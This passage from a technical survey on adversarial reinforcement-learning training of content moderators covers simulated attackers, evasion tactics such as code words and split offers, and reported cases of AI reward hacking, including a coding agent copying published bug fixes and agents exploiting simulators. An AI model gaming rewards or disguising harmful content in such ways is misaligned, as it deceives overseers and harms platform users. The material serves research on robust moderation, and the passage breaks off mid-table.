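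Two recent simulators model a platform's users in more detail, although neither includes users who disguise their posts. The first is COSMOS, which compares moderation strategies on a social network. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) describes how a language model plays 30 users, each with a profile that includes age, income, politics and personality. Each simulation runs twice, with the same users acting at the same moments. One run has no moderation, while in the other, users who post toxic content receive a warning message or move closer to a ban. Both runs share a random seed, so the model writes identical text in each until moderation changes something. Any later differences come from the moderation, either directly or through replies to a changed post.

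This design lets researchers measure how much harmless content is lost to a ban. When COSMOS banned users at their second toxic post, total toxicity fell by about half, but 45 percent of all posts and comments disappeared, harmless ones included. The ban did little better than chance at picking out toxic content. Part of the loss was indirect, because nobody could reply to a post that a banned user never wrote. COSMOS leaves out likes, follows and reposts, and about 7 percent of its posts and comments were repetitive, faulty output from the language model. A moderator trained on such text could learn to recognise the faults.

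The second simulator uses no language model. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 users over 100 time steps. Each user has separate tendencies to post, be harmful and attract engagement. The moderator can do nothing, warn the user, demote or remove a post, or ban its author. The users' reactions are based on measurements from real platforms. On average, a warning lowers a user's later harmfulness by 10 percent, and a removal lowers both harmfulness and activity by 20 percent. Reactions vary, and a few users get worse.

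Tessa and colleagues score each strategy by how far the platform drifts from its targets for harm, activity and engagement, so lower is better. Removing every post above a fixed harm score did worse than not moderating at all (0.65 against 0.46) because it drove down activity and engagement. Two controllers that weighed the later effects of each action scored 0.08 and 0.06. One of them relied heavily on early bans when it looked no more than one step ahead, but largely stopped using them when it looked 50 steps ahead. A moderator cannot learn to avoid early bans from a simulation in which banned members would have posted nothing more.

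The simulated users become milder after a removal, while the Roblox players tried again. Both patterns can be accurate because the platform measurements average over many users, whereas Kaushik and Hasan deliberately chose players who kept running into the filter. A realistic marketplace simulation needs both kinds of user, with the persistent ones in the minority.

### Deciding what each side can see

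Tessa and colleagues simulate each post as a harm score between 0 and 1, with no text, and the moderator sees the exact score. This suits a study of how to respond to violations that a platform has already recognised, but it means an attacker cannot disguise a post. Hicks and colleagues call information that a simulator can supply and a live system cannot "magic" observations.

Magic observations can also enter by accident. The simulator might number its accounts so that all the sellers come last, or show the moderator a risk score that depends on the true labels of a user's earlier posts. Such a score is harmless inside the reward, which only the training program uses. But a score the moderator can see should use only information the moderator would have once deployed, such as its own past decisions and reports from other members.

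Hicks and colleagues also warn against showing the defender less than a human operator would see. When a seller splits an offer across two posts, a moderator that receives one post at a time can raise its reward only by blocking innocent-looking halves, and it will then block similar posts from ordinary members. If the attacker uses fragmentation, the moderator's input has to include neighbouring posts.

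The simulated attacker should also receive only the feedback that the platform gives real users. A simulated seller that could read the moderator's probability would find the moderator's weak points much faster than real sellers can. That feedback varies by platform. A Roblox player sees which words the filter has masked, a seller on a marketplace that only sends removal notices learns less, and a seller whose post is quietly demoted may learn nothing for days.

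The last choice is whether the two sides take strict turns. Many simulators require this, and Hicks and colleagues report that it noticeably affects what the defender learns. On the marketplace, buyers may see an offer while it waits for a human reviewer. If the simulation always pauses until the reviewer has decided, escalation appears harmless, and the moderator will escalate too often. Where strict turns are hard to avoid, Hicks and colleagues advise testing how much the trained policy depends on them.

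### Strengths and limits of rules

Rules save labor because nobody has to label their output by hand. They are also repeatable, so a team can test two moderators on the same attacks. The labels are reliable as long as the original post was a clear violation and the disguise stays below the cap.

Rules also let developers control how often each tactic appears in training, so a tactic found in one real post in 100,000 can make up a tenth of the training attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group for AI systems that carry out tasks. It lists 185 variants of risk, and its benchmarks include examples of every one. But the list deliberately excludes risks that a single message does not reveal, so it would leave out fragmentation, the most common tactic on Roblox.

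Another objection is that if a disguise is simple enough to write as a rule, another rule can often undo it. Kaushik and Hasan recommend catching spelling tricks with pattern matching and regularly updated lists of slang, which may be faster, cheaper and more accurate than a language model. The language model can then be used for serious cases such as adults grooming children. If the marketplace already has such a filter, reinforcement learning against a program that swaps characters may add very little. Rules that produce code words, fragments and retries are harder to write, but they are more useful for training because the moderator has to interpret context.

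The slang lists also go out of date, and a rule-based attacker can adapt only in ways that somebody wrote down. Simulators can avoid this by letting language models choose the wording. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), some models play users who talk to each other and change their language to get past a supervising model. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) adds genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the more successful variants. Such systems can produce disguises that no designer thought of, and a learned attacker also trains on its successes. But the designer can no longer assume that a post's original label is still correct after it is rewritten.

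The most serious weakness of a rule-based attacker is that its rules leave regular patterns in the text and timing of its posts, which a moderator can learn instead of the policy.

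## How a moderator learns to exploit a rule-based attacker

Reinforcement learning gives a moderator the same reward for flagging an offer of sleeping tablets whether it understands the offer or only notices a quirk of the script that wrote it. The script has no reward to maximize, so at this stage only the moderator learns to exploit the other.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that succeeded in ways their makers did not expect. It separates reward hacking caused by a reward that encourages the wrong behavior, where the designer has to change the reward, from reward hacking caused by a gap in the simulated world, where the reward is sensible and the designer has to repair the world. A moderation simulation can have both faults. The next two examples are invented and show one fault each, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

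### A constructed example: farming

Suppose a simulated seller posts an offer of tablets ten times, but the episode ends early if the moderator suspends the account. The moderator catches each post with probability 0.9, earning +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss.

A moderator that never suspends averages nine catches and one miss, for a reward of 8. A moderator that suspends at the first catch gains one point for that catch and loses one for each earlier miss. The chance of missing the first offer is 0.1, the chance of missing the first two is 0.01, and so on. These chances sum to an average of about 0.11 misses, so the reward averages about 0.89.

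| Strategy | Offers caught | Offers that reach buyers | Reward: +1 per catch, −1 per miss | Reward: −1 per miss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never suspends | 9 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| Suspends at the first catch | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Suspends before the first post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward, the moderator that never suspends earns nine times as much and lets through nine times as many offers. Training would teach a moderator to keep the seller on the site, because each new offer earns it 0.8 points on average.

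A larger penalty for misses does not help much. If the moderator loses b points for each miss, another offer from the same seller is worth 0.9 − 0.1b, which stays positive until b passes 9. The marketplace's penalty of 2 is far below that. If the moderator's catch rate rises from 90 to 99 percent, b would have to pass 99, so the better the moderator reads posts, the more it gains by farming.

Penalizing only misses reverses the ranking, as the last column shows, because the moderator can then gain only by letting fewer offers reach buyers. But the best strategy in that column is to suspend every account before it posts anything, so wrongful suspensions need their own penalty.

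The right penalty depends on how many innocent members the simulation contains. If ordinary members also post ten times each and the moderator wrongly flags 1 percent of their posts, suspending at the first flag removes 9.6 percent of them, while waiting for a second flag removes only 0.4 percent. The table gives the total points per seller, with one point for each offer that reaches a buyer and one for each wrongful suspension, so lower is better.

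| Strategy | 99 members per seller | One member per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspends | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suspends at the first flag | 9.58 | 0.21 |
| Suspends at the second flag | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On a site where one account in a hundred belongs to a seller, waiting for the second flag is best. A moderator trained on equal numbers of sellers and members would learn to suspend at the first flag, and on the real site it would remove more than nine innocent members for every seller. The designer can correct for this by penalizing wrongful suspensions 99 times as heavily during training. But the calculation still assumes that false flags fall on members at random. While sellers are calling their tablets "buttons", a member who sells real buttons will collect a second flag almost as fast as a seller does.

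Agents have also farmed rewards in games. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each unit of a small army is a separate learning agent, the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. In an older case, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players but never finished the race.

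Most published moderators judge one post at a time. They cannot farm an attacker for reward because their decisions don't affect which post arrives next. The risk arises when a platform trains a moderator on whole accounts over days or weeks, which is necessary for the moderator to learn when to suspend them.

### A constructed example: the fingerprint

In this example the reward is sound, but the simulation is flawed. The script inserts the same decorative symbol into every offer, and the simulated members never use it, so blocking every post with the symbol is always correct in the simulation.

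The moderator would learn this rule quickly. Suppose answers based on a post's meaning are right 85 percent of the time, and a few sampled answers happen to mention the symbol and are always right. In any group where the two kinds of answer disagree, GRPO raises the probability of the ones that mention the symbol. Eventually every answer in every group is correct and learning stops, so the moderator gets no further training in recognising an offer of medicine.

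The marketplace then uses this moderator on a million real posts, 1 percent of which are harmful. Real sellers use the symbol in 10 percent of their offers. Ordinary members, who think it looks nice, use it in 5 percent of their posts.

| | Contain the symbol (blocked) | Do not contain it (left up) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Allowed posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

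The moderator blocks 1,000 of the 10,000 harmful posts and 49,500 harmless ones. Its precision is 1,000 out of 50,500, or about 2 percent. Blocking posts at random would give 1 percent.

To fix this, the designer has to make both simulated members and simulated sellers use the symbol as often as real ones do. If only the members' use is corrected, so that 5 percent of simulated allowed posts contain the symbol and every simulated offer still does, the symbol rule is right 97.5 percent of the time on an even mix, compared with 85 percent for a moderator that reads for meaning. Lowering the sellers' use to the real 10 percent drops the rule's accuracy to 52.5 percent, and reading for meaning becomes the better strategy.

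A designer would probably notice a symbol that appears in every attack, but other patterns are harder to see. The script may always choose the same replacement for a letter, or wait the same amount of time before each retry. A simulated seller that uses its tactics in a fixed order always follows a blocked misspelling with a code word, so the moderator can learn to block that account's next post regardless of its content. On the real site, the next post might be a lamp listing from a member whose blocked misspelling was innocent.

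### Leaving the simulation, or steering it

A trained agent can also avoid the task by getting another part of the software to do it. Jakob Foerster described such a case to Dharna and colleagues, again from the StarCraft challenge. In the first experiments, the agents ran out of the simulator's "field of control", where StarCraft's built-in computer player took over the units and was competent enough to win. Because the reward rose steadily, the researchers believed that their teams of agents were learning to win small battles, until they looked at the behaviour. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over the units.

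A moderation simulation can have the same flaw. Suppose that when the moderator's answer is late or in the wrong format, the software passes the post to the platform's existing filter and gives the moderator the reward for the filter's decision. The moderator can then earn more by writing nonsense on posts where the filter is more accurate. It can also avoid judging posts by sending them to the simulated human reviewer, if the designer makes her always right and sets too small a penalty for using her. Neither problem would be visible in the reward curve.

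If a model generates the simulated world, the agent may also be able to steer it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate it. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing and put out fireballs as they formed. The trick doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that the agent could read the network's internal state, which made the weak spots easier to find.

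A simulation in which language models play a platform's users is a generated world of this kind. The models tend to be cooperative, so a moderator that can write warnings might discover a wording that makes every simulated seller apologise and leave. The designer would mistake this for evidence that warnings are very effective.

When researchers fix one exploit, the agent often finds another. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, the hiders first learned to take a wall and keep running away across an endless plain. The researchers fenced the arena and penalised leaving it. The seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes over the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the arena wall.

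### What experiments have measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of simulator exploitation in a moderator for a real platform. Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta reported the nearest result, in which explanations shrank to a bare label. That shortcut came from the reward alone, since Meta trained on labelled posts without a simulated attacker. The direct evidence comes from other fields.

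The cleanest comparison comes from *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which generates training tasks for customer-service agents. In each task, an agent deals with a simulated customer and has to change a company's database correctly. The reward compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent cannot raise its score by persuading a judge. This removes one alternative explanation for the results below.

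The team at Baidu and Tsinghua University trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The only difference was the customer's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much its wording varies. At 0.1 the customer said nearly the same thing every time, and at 1.0 its replies varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer received more reward, and its reward rose faster.

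The team then tested both agents on a standard benchmark with a different language model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The agent trained with the predictable customer improved at first, peaked at around step 600 to 700 on the retail tasks, and then declined sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The same agent did not decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the customer. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

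Simulator exploitation should produce this pattern, which arose without a hand-written script. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew helpful replies from one model, but they do not identify the phrasings. The comparison also covers only one pair of training settings. Moderation differs further in that a seller of tablets, unlike a customer, does not want the agent to succeed.

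Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants by reinforcement learning against several kinds of simulated user, keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a user. The assistant trained with it earned more reward as training went on, but in a study with 283 participants it won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. Another simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots, and the assistant trained with it won 58.1 percent of its comparisons.

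The closest match to a rule-based attacker is in network defence, where simulators include scripts that try to break in. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the winning entry in a public contest that used a simulated network of 13 computers. One script is given the network's layout and heads straight for the most important server, while the other has to explore. The team trained one defender against each script and tested each defender against both. Scores are penalties, so zero is perfect.

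| Defender | Against the direct script | Against the exploring script |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the direct script | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained on the exploring script | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller that picks one of the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random pick between the two | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each specialist did well against its own script and several times worse against the other. The defender that had practised against the exploring script lost only about 7 points to it, so the other defender's score of −61.05 against that script reflects what that defender had failed to learn rather than just the script's difficulty.

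An easier opponent can also make a defender perform worse. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) took the Cardiff team's defender, which had won the contest's second edition, and changed the attack scripts so that they did nothing on about half of their turns. The defender's score got worse by as much as 1,982 percent. Good scores in this contest are close to zero, which inflates the percentage, but a defender that understood the attack should have done better against a slower attacker. The Cardiff defender had mistaken the slowed exploring script for the direct one and applied the wrong specialist.

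King and colleagues tested one of their own agents against a new attacker in the same way, and it scored about as well as before or better. The agent treats the network as a graph of connected machines. This comparison favours their own method, but they also report a failure. When they changed the order in which the simulator listed the computers, the same agent's score fell to −1,951, about the same as for random moves, because it depended on the arbitrary numbering.

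Scripts are also easy to predict. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, built several defenders for the same contest. For comparison, they trained another that had perfect information about the attacker's progress and knew which script it faced. Against the direct script, their two best ordinary defenders beat the fully informed one despite false alarms and missed signals. They write that this is probably because the script follows a fixed path, so a defender can anticipate it from imperfect information.

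These results probably carry over to moderation in part. The network defenders were trained from scratch on short lists of numbers, so they had little to rely on except regularities. A moderator that starts as a language model has already learned what a sleeping tablet is, which should make it easier to train to read for meaning. However, that prior knowledge did not protect the customer-service agents, which also started as language models.

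### Rewarding what reaches users

The fix for farming is to reward the outcome the platform cares about. Hicks and colleagues advise designers of network simulations to prefer *sparse* rewards, which depend on a few states that matter, over points for many actions. They argue that detailed points introduce arbitrary trade-offs that an agent can exploit. On the marketplace, the moderator could receive one penalty for each buyer who sees an offer of tablets and another for each innocent member it blocks or suspends.

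Such a reward gives the moderator less to learn from. In the farming example, a moderator that suspends at the first catch lets nothing through in 90 percent of episodes. With groups of eight episodes, about 43 percent of groups would contain no miss, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. Hicks and colleagues accept that sparse rewards have to leave enough signal for learning.

The simulation also needs buyers, and their habits give the moderator another regularity to exploit. If the simulated buyers visit only on the hour, an offer posted just after the hour and removed fifty minutes later does no harm in training, so the moderator could learn to delay removals.

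Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend measuring outcomes separately from reward. Many researchers report only the average reward, but they suggest measuring how often attackers reach a machine and which machines they reach. Measuring outcomes in the marketplace would expose farming at once, because the reward would rise while the number of offers reaching buyers stayed the same.

### Varying the attacker

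The usual remedy for fingerprints is to vary the simulated seller. The designer can choose some tactics at random, and can also draw new settings for the seller in each episode and hide them from the moderator. One seller might retry up to six times with long pauses and favour code words, while the next gives up after a single block. The moderator then has to infer what kind of seller it faces from the seller's behaviour, as it would on the real site.

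LOGIGEN supports this remedy, since the varied customer produced the more robust agent. Zeng and colleagues call temperature only a first step and propose using several language models as customers, giving the customers different personalities, and letting them interrupt or make mistakes.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a limit to training with simulated users. They trained customer-service agents with simulated users whose messages were incomplete because software replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" 20 or 40 percent of the time. The standard remedy for a mismatch between training and use is to train under the harder conditions, so they tested whether practice with such users helps an agent serve them. The table gives the success rates of their larger model on retail tasks.

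| Trained with | Tested with complete messages | Tested with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 20% of sentences missing | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% of sentences missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training with weak users did not improve results with weak users, and it lowered results with ordinary users by seven to nine points. Neither mixing the two kinds of user nor gradually making the messages less complete gave a gain larger than the difference between repeated runs.

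Bao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO giving every turn of a conversation the same credit, so a good question early in a failed conversation counts as a mistake. Their method, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task needs and what is still missing, then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. On booking tasks with 40 percent of sentences missing, STAGPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.0 to 76.8 percent. That gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread the team saw among three runs of one configuration, so the result needs repeating.

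The study concerns lost information, and most disguises leave the offer readable in the post, so it is most relevant to sellers who split an offer over several posts. Adding more split offers to the simulation may not teach the moderator to connect them unless training can also credit the step where it connected two posts.

Designers also choose how widely to vary the settings. If the range is narrow, the moderator can learn patterns specific to the simulation. A very wide range produces many unrealistic sellers. Designers can get some guidance from real data. Suh and colleagues tried to make their role-playing users more realistic by giving them real opening messages, and then personalities as well. Both changes improved the assistants, but on a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with a fine-tuned user still beat the best of the others in 58.5 percent of comparisons. Using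 a larger language model as the role-player brought no clear gain.

### Using several attackers

A moderator trained against several scripts may learn to tell them apart instead of learning a more general defence. Foley and Highnam's controller scored well against both of its scripted opponents because it had learned to recognise which one it faced and call the right specialist. That works well against exactly two opponents, but a marketplace faces sellers who follow neither script. The slowed attackers that King and colleagues built show what can happen when such a system guesses wrong.

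A single moderator can reach the same solution inside one network, without a separate controller. Wolk and colleagues switched randomly between the two scripted attackers during training to avoid overfitting. Their defenders still did worse overall against a new attacker, even though it was less efficient than the two they had trained against.

Memorising attacks gets harder as the number of scripts grows, and at some number, learning what the attacks have in common should become easier than learning each one. None of these experiments shows what that number is for network defence, let alone for text.

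### Reading what the moderator wrote

The StarCraft researchers found their problem by watching the agents play. If a moderator writes out its reasoning, people can read it to look for shortcuts. The posts worth checking are the ones it got right with full reward, because a shortcut can also produce correct decisions.

Developers of coding agents already do this on a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a language model to repair software. The agent sometimes looked up the published fix for a bug and based its own repair on it, which passed the tests and earned the reward. The developers list several such cases, with the agent's stated intent beside its next action. They now screen environments for loopholes before training and audit the agent's behaviour throughout. They also wrote corrected versions of the cheating examples for the model to learn from.

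The coding agent stated its intent openly, but a moderator might not. At Meta, some models wrote fluent arguments for the right label that had no basis in the policy, so an explanation that mentions prescription rules does not prove that the rules decided the case. The marketplace could test the moderator directly by deleting the symbol from a thousand simulated offers that the moderator blocked, adding it to a thousand posts that the moderator allowed, and running both sets again. If the verdicts change, the moderator was relying on the symbol. But this kind of test only finds quirks that somebody already suspects.

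### Comparing trained and untrained scripts

The team can check for this without guessing which quirk the moderator may have exploited. They keep one or more scripts out of training, then compare the moderator's scores on the training scripts and the held-out ones. A large gap suggests that the moderator has learned the habits of the scripts it practised on. The gap can be wide even in carefully built simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained a network attacker that won 99.1 percent of episodes in its own simulator and 47.4 percent in a different one.

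A moderator may score poorly on a held-out script simply because that script is harder. To check this, a second moderator can be trained and tested on the held-out script, as in Foley and Highnam's crossed table. If the second moderator scores well, the first one's poor score reflects its own weakness rather than the script's difficulty.

The comparison is most useful during training. In LOGIGEN, the agent trained with the predictable customer kept improving with the unfamiliar one until about step 600, and the training reward did not predict the decline that followed. A team that tests on an untrained script every hundred steps can stop near the peak. But if the team uses that script many times to decide when to stop, it is partly training on the script and needs a different one for the final measurement.

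Suh and colleagues found that testing assistants against an unfamiliar simulated user led to the same conclusion as their study with people. The assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did well with the role-players. Testing against an unfamiliar simulator can therefore be a cheap substitute for some human testing, provided that the simulator is based on real behaviour. Two scripts by the same programmer are likely to share patterns, such as relying on one symbol or never having members retry, and a moderator that exploits a shared pattern will score equally well against both.

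## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

A learned attacker rewrites posts freely, so it can change their meaning as well as their wording, and a badly chosen reward reinforces changes in meaning.

### DuoGuard's training loop

In *DuoGuard*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such an attacker to improve a guardrail for chat models in English, French, German and Spanish. (The 2026 conference version is called *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.) Their moderator is a classifier with half a billion parameters that returns labels without any reasoning. The attacker started as a Llama model with eight billion parameters that other developers had modified to stop it refusing requests.

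One iteration has five steps.

1. The team takes an example with a known label, called a *seed*, from a pool of about two million that it assembled from public data sets.
2. The attacker receives the seed, its label and a target language, and writes eight new prompts. For a harmful seed the instruction asks for a toxic prompt, and for a harmless seed it asks for a safe one. Both instructions ask for text that is subtle and "open to interpretation".
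3. A copy of the attacker from before training rates each new prompt for harm from 1 to 5. The team keeps prompts from harmful seeds that score 3 or more and prompts from safe seeds that score 2 or less. It also drops refusals and any prompt more than 200 characters longer or shorter than its seed.
4. The current classifier labels the remaining prompts. Those it gets wrong join the training set under the seed's label.
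5. The team trains a new classifier from scratch on the enlarged set, for the sake of stability, and trains the attacker to write more prompts like the ones that succeeded.

Suppose the seed is the marketplace's advertisement for leftover sleeping tablets. The classifier flags five of the eight rewrites and misses three. Two of those three still offer tablets, so they join the training set as violations. The third now advertises a lamp, and the harm rating should remove it. Generating the rewrites takes about 48 hours of computing per iteration, compared with 16 hours to train the attacker and 10 to train the classifier.

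### Learning from pairs

The attacker's reward for a rewrite x of a seed with label y is

r = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the seed's label. If the classifier thinks a rewritten offer is a violation with probability 0.9, the attacker earns 0.11. If the probability drops to 0.3, it earns 1.20. The classifier's own training tries to reduce the same quantity, so the two models pull it in opposite directions. Deng and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions this contest settles into an equilibrium.

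In practice they don't feed the reward into an algorithm like GRPO. They use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts where one is better than the other. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen *reference model*, usually its own starting point. For a preferred text w and a dispreferred text l, it computes

z = β [ log( p(w) / p_ref(w) ) − log( p(l) / p_ref(l) ) ]

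and minimises −log σ(z), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first logarithm grows as the model makes w more probable than the reference model does, and the second grows in the same way for l. At the start both models are the same, z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. With β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63, but with β = 0.01 it barely moves. Because the pressure on a pair eases only as z grows, a small β lets the model travel a long way from the reference before it stops. DuoGuard uses 0.01.

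DPO can work from texts written in advance, so it takes less compute and trains more stably than algorithms that need fresh samples at every update. But each pair records only which text is better, not how badly the classifier failed. In DuoGuard, both texts in a pair normally keep a harm rating that matches their seed, but only the preferred one fooled the classifier. A rewrite that fooled the classifier by losing its harm serves as the dispreferred text only when the seed has no better candidate, so the attacker is usually neither penalized nor rewarded for such rewrites.

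### Where DuoGuard's gains came from

DuoGuard averages an F1 of 74.9 out of 100 on six English benchmarks. LlamaGuard3, a guardrail from Meta with sixteen times as many parameters, averages 63.4.

| English benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5 billion) | LlamaGuard3 (8 billion) | Its training set is in DuoGuard's seed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | No |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | No |
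| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | Yes |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | Yes |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | No |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | No |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | |

LlamaGuard3 scores higher than DuoGuard on two of the six benchmarks. RTP-LX accounts for more than seven of the 11.5 points in the average gap, and without it the gap is about five points. DuoGuard was also trained on examples from the same collections as two of the tests, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. LlamaGuard3 has since fallen behind a newer guardrail. On a different benchmark covering 17 languages, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an F1 of about 66 for LlamaGuard3 and 83.1 for its own 0.8-billion-parameter guardrail.

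The training data from Deng and colleagues' loop clearly helped. The one-billion-parameter Llama model that underlies the small LlamaGuard3 averaged 75.7 in English when trained on this data, compared with 45.2 for LlamaGuard3 itself. But the data contains the seeds as well as the attacker's rewrites, and the seeds alone can make a large difference. In a test with no attacker, adding French seeds to English ones raised the score on a French translation of the OpenAI benchmark from 51.3 to 65.2, and the Spanish and German scores by 7.4 and 12.9 points.

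The loop's own contribution is harder to isolate. Scores in the three other languages rose substantially after the first iteration and had nearly caught up with English by the second. But in the published algorithm, the attacker produces the first batch of rewrites before it has had any training, so the gain from that round did not come from reinforcement learning. English makes up 81 percent of the seeds but only 13 percent of the first batch of rewrites, so the classifier was getting examples it had just misclassified, in the languages it lacked. The trained attacker could contribute only from the second iteration onwards. To measure the effect of that training, Deng and colleagues would have to rerun the second iteration with an untrained attacker, and they report no such comparison.

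DuoGuard is good evidence that a model can supply missing data for a guardrail, but weak evidence that the model needs to learn how to attack.

### A reward that pays for wrong labels

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple tried the same kind of reward with GRPO in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) and had less success. They used a 300-million-parameter classifier and a seven-billion-parameter attacker. The attacker was told to write either a safe or an unsafe prompt, which determined the label, and its reward was the classifier's loss. The attacker wrote 10,000 examples, and the classifier then trained on them.

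The team tested each version of the classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The last column shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

| Classifier trained on | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| The same, plus examples from an attacker trained by ordinary supervised learning | 0.572 | 0.783 |
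| The same, after one round of reinforcement learning for the attacker | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Supervised training of the attacker lowered the classifier's F1 but raised its area under the curve, so the classifier probably ranked prompts better and needed a different threshold. The first round of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, and the second lowered both scores. The team read the generated text and found that the attacker was writing unsafe prompts under the "safe" label and safe prompts under the "unsafe" label.

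The arithmetic of the reward explains why. Take two rewrites of the marketplace's advertisement, both carrying the label "violation".

| Rewrite | Moderator's probability of "violation" | Reward (classifier's loss) |
|---|---|---|
| A disguised offer of tablets | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| An advertisement for a lamp | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The second rewrite gets almost four times the reward of the first, even though the moderator judges the second correctly and the first incorrectly. The loss measures disagreement with the seed's label, even when the rewrite has made that label wrong. The gap widens as the moderator improves. Once it gives the disguised offer a probability of 0.60 and the lamp 0.001, the rewards are 0.51 and 6.91. The same problem occurs with allowed seeds. If the attacker turns a member's question about old tablets into a real offer and the moderator correctly gives "allowed" a probability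 of 0.02, the reward is 3.91.

The moderator then trains on these examples. Suppose its data contain 100 genuine lamp advertisements labelled as allowed, and the attacker adds 300 lamp advertisements labelled as violations. The moderator minimises its loss by giving a lamp advertisement a 300/400, or 75 percent, probability of being a violation. This is above the marketplace's 40 percent threshold, so the moderator starts removing lamp advertisements.

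Some of Apple's examples are less clear-cut than the lamp example. One prompt that the attacker wrote as "safe" asks for a history presentation on the causes of mass shootings in the United States, which many policies would allow. A moderator needs practice on such cases, and a classifier that flags them is wrong. High loss can therefore come from a wrong label or a valuable example, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

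### Checking the label

Ilin and colleagues also used loss to clean their data. They dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable errors, then trained on the remaining examples with above-average loss, which they describe as "hard but learnable". This rule would remove the lamp, but it would also remove offers that use new code words and that the moderator confidently judges harmless, which are the examples a platform wants most.

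Checking the meaning of the text is safer. DuoGuard does this with its harm rating, though the rater is the untrained version of the attacker and a middling score of 3 is enough for a harmful seed. Ilin and colleagues had several language models vote on each label and discarded examples where the vote contradicted it. Separately, they tried keeping only synthetic examples that closely resembled real ones. This raised F1 on ToxicChat to 0.77, from 0.55 when training on a million unfiltered examples. The real examples also came from ToxicChat, which probably inflates the gain, but 0.22 is a large difference for a filter.

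If an attacker's reward depends on passing a check, it can learn to exploit gaps in that check. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that learns to write false statements to train a detector. When the model was rewarded only for fooling the detector, it found shortcuts. The developers then withheld reward from answers that failed certain criteria, but the model began giving trivial or meaningless answers or refusing to answer, so they had to add a separate penalty for those responses.

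Filtering the attacker's examples after it writes them also doesn't change what it is rewarded for. If the lamp example still earns 4.61 during training, the attacker will keep writing examples like it, and the filter will discard more and more of its output.

### Multiplying evasion by harm

The reward itself can require both evasion and harm. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, do this for attacks on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reward is a product,

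R = S × I.

S is 0 if the chat model refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score I is a judge model's estimate, also between 0 and 1, of how far the answer fulfils the original harmful request.

They argue that adding the two scores would reward the attacker for avoiding refusal even if it dropped the harmful content. To see the difference in the marketplace example, let evasion be 1 minus the probability the moderator assigns to a violation, and let preserved harm be the share of buyers who would understand that tablets are for sale.

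| Rewrite | Evasion | Preserved harm | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for a lamp | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
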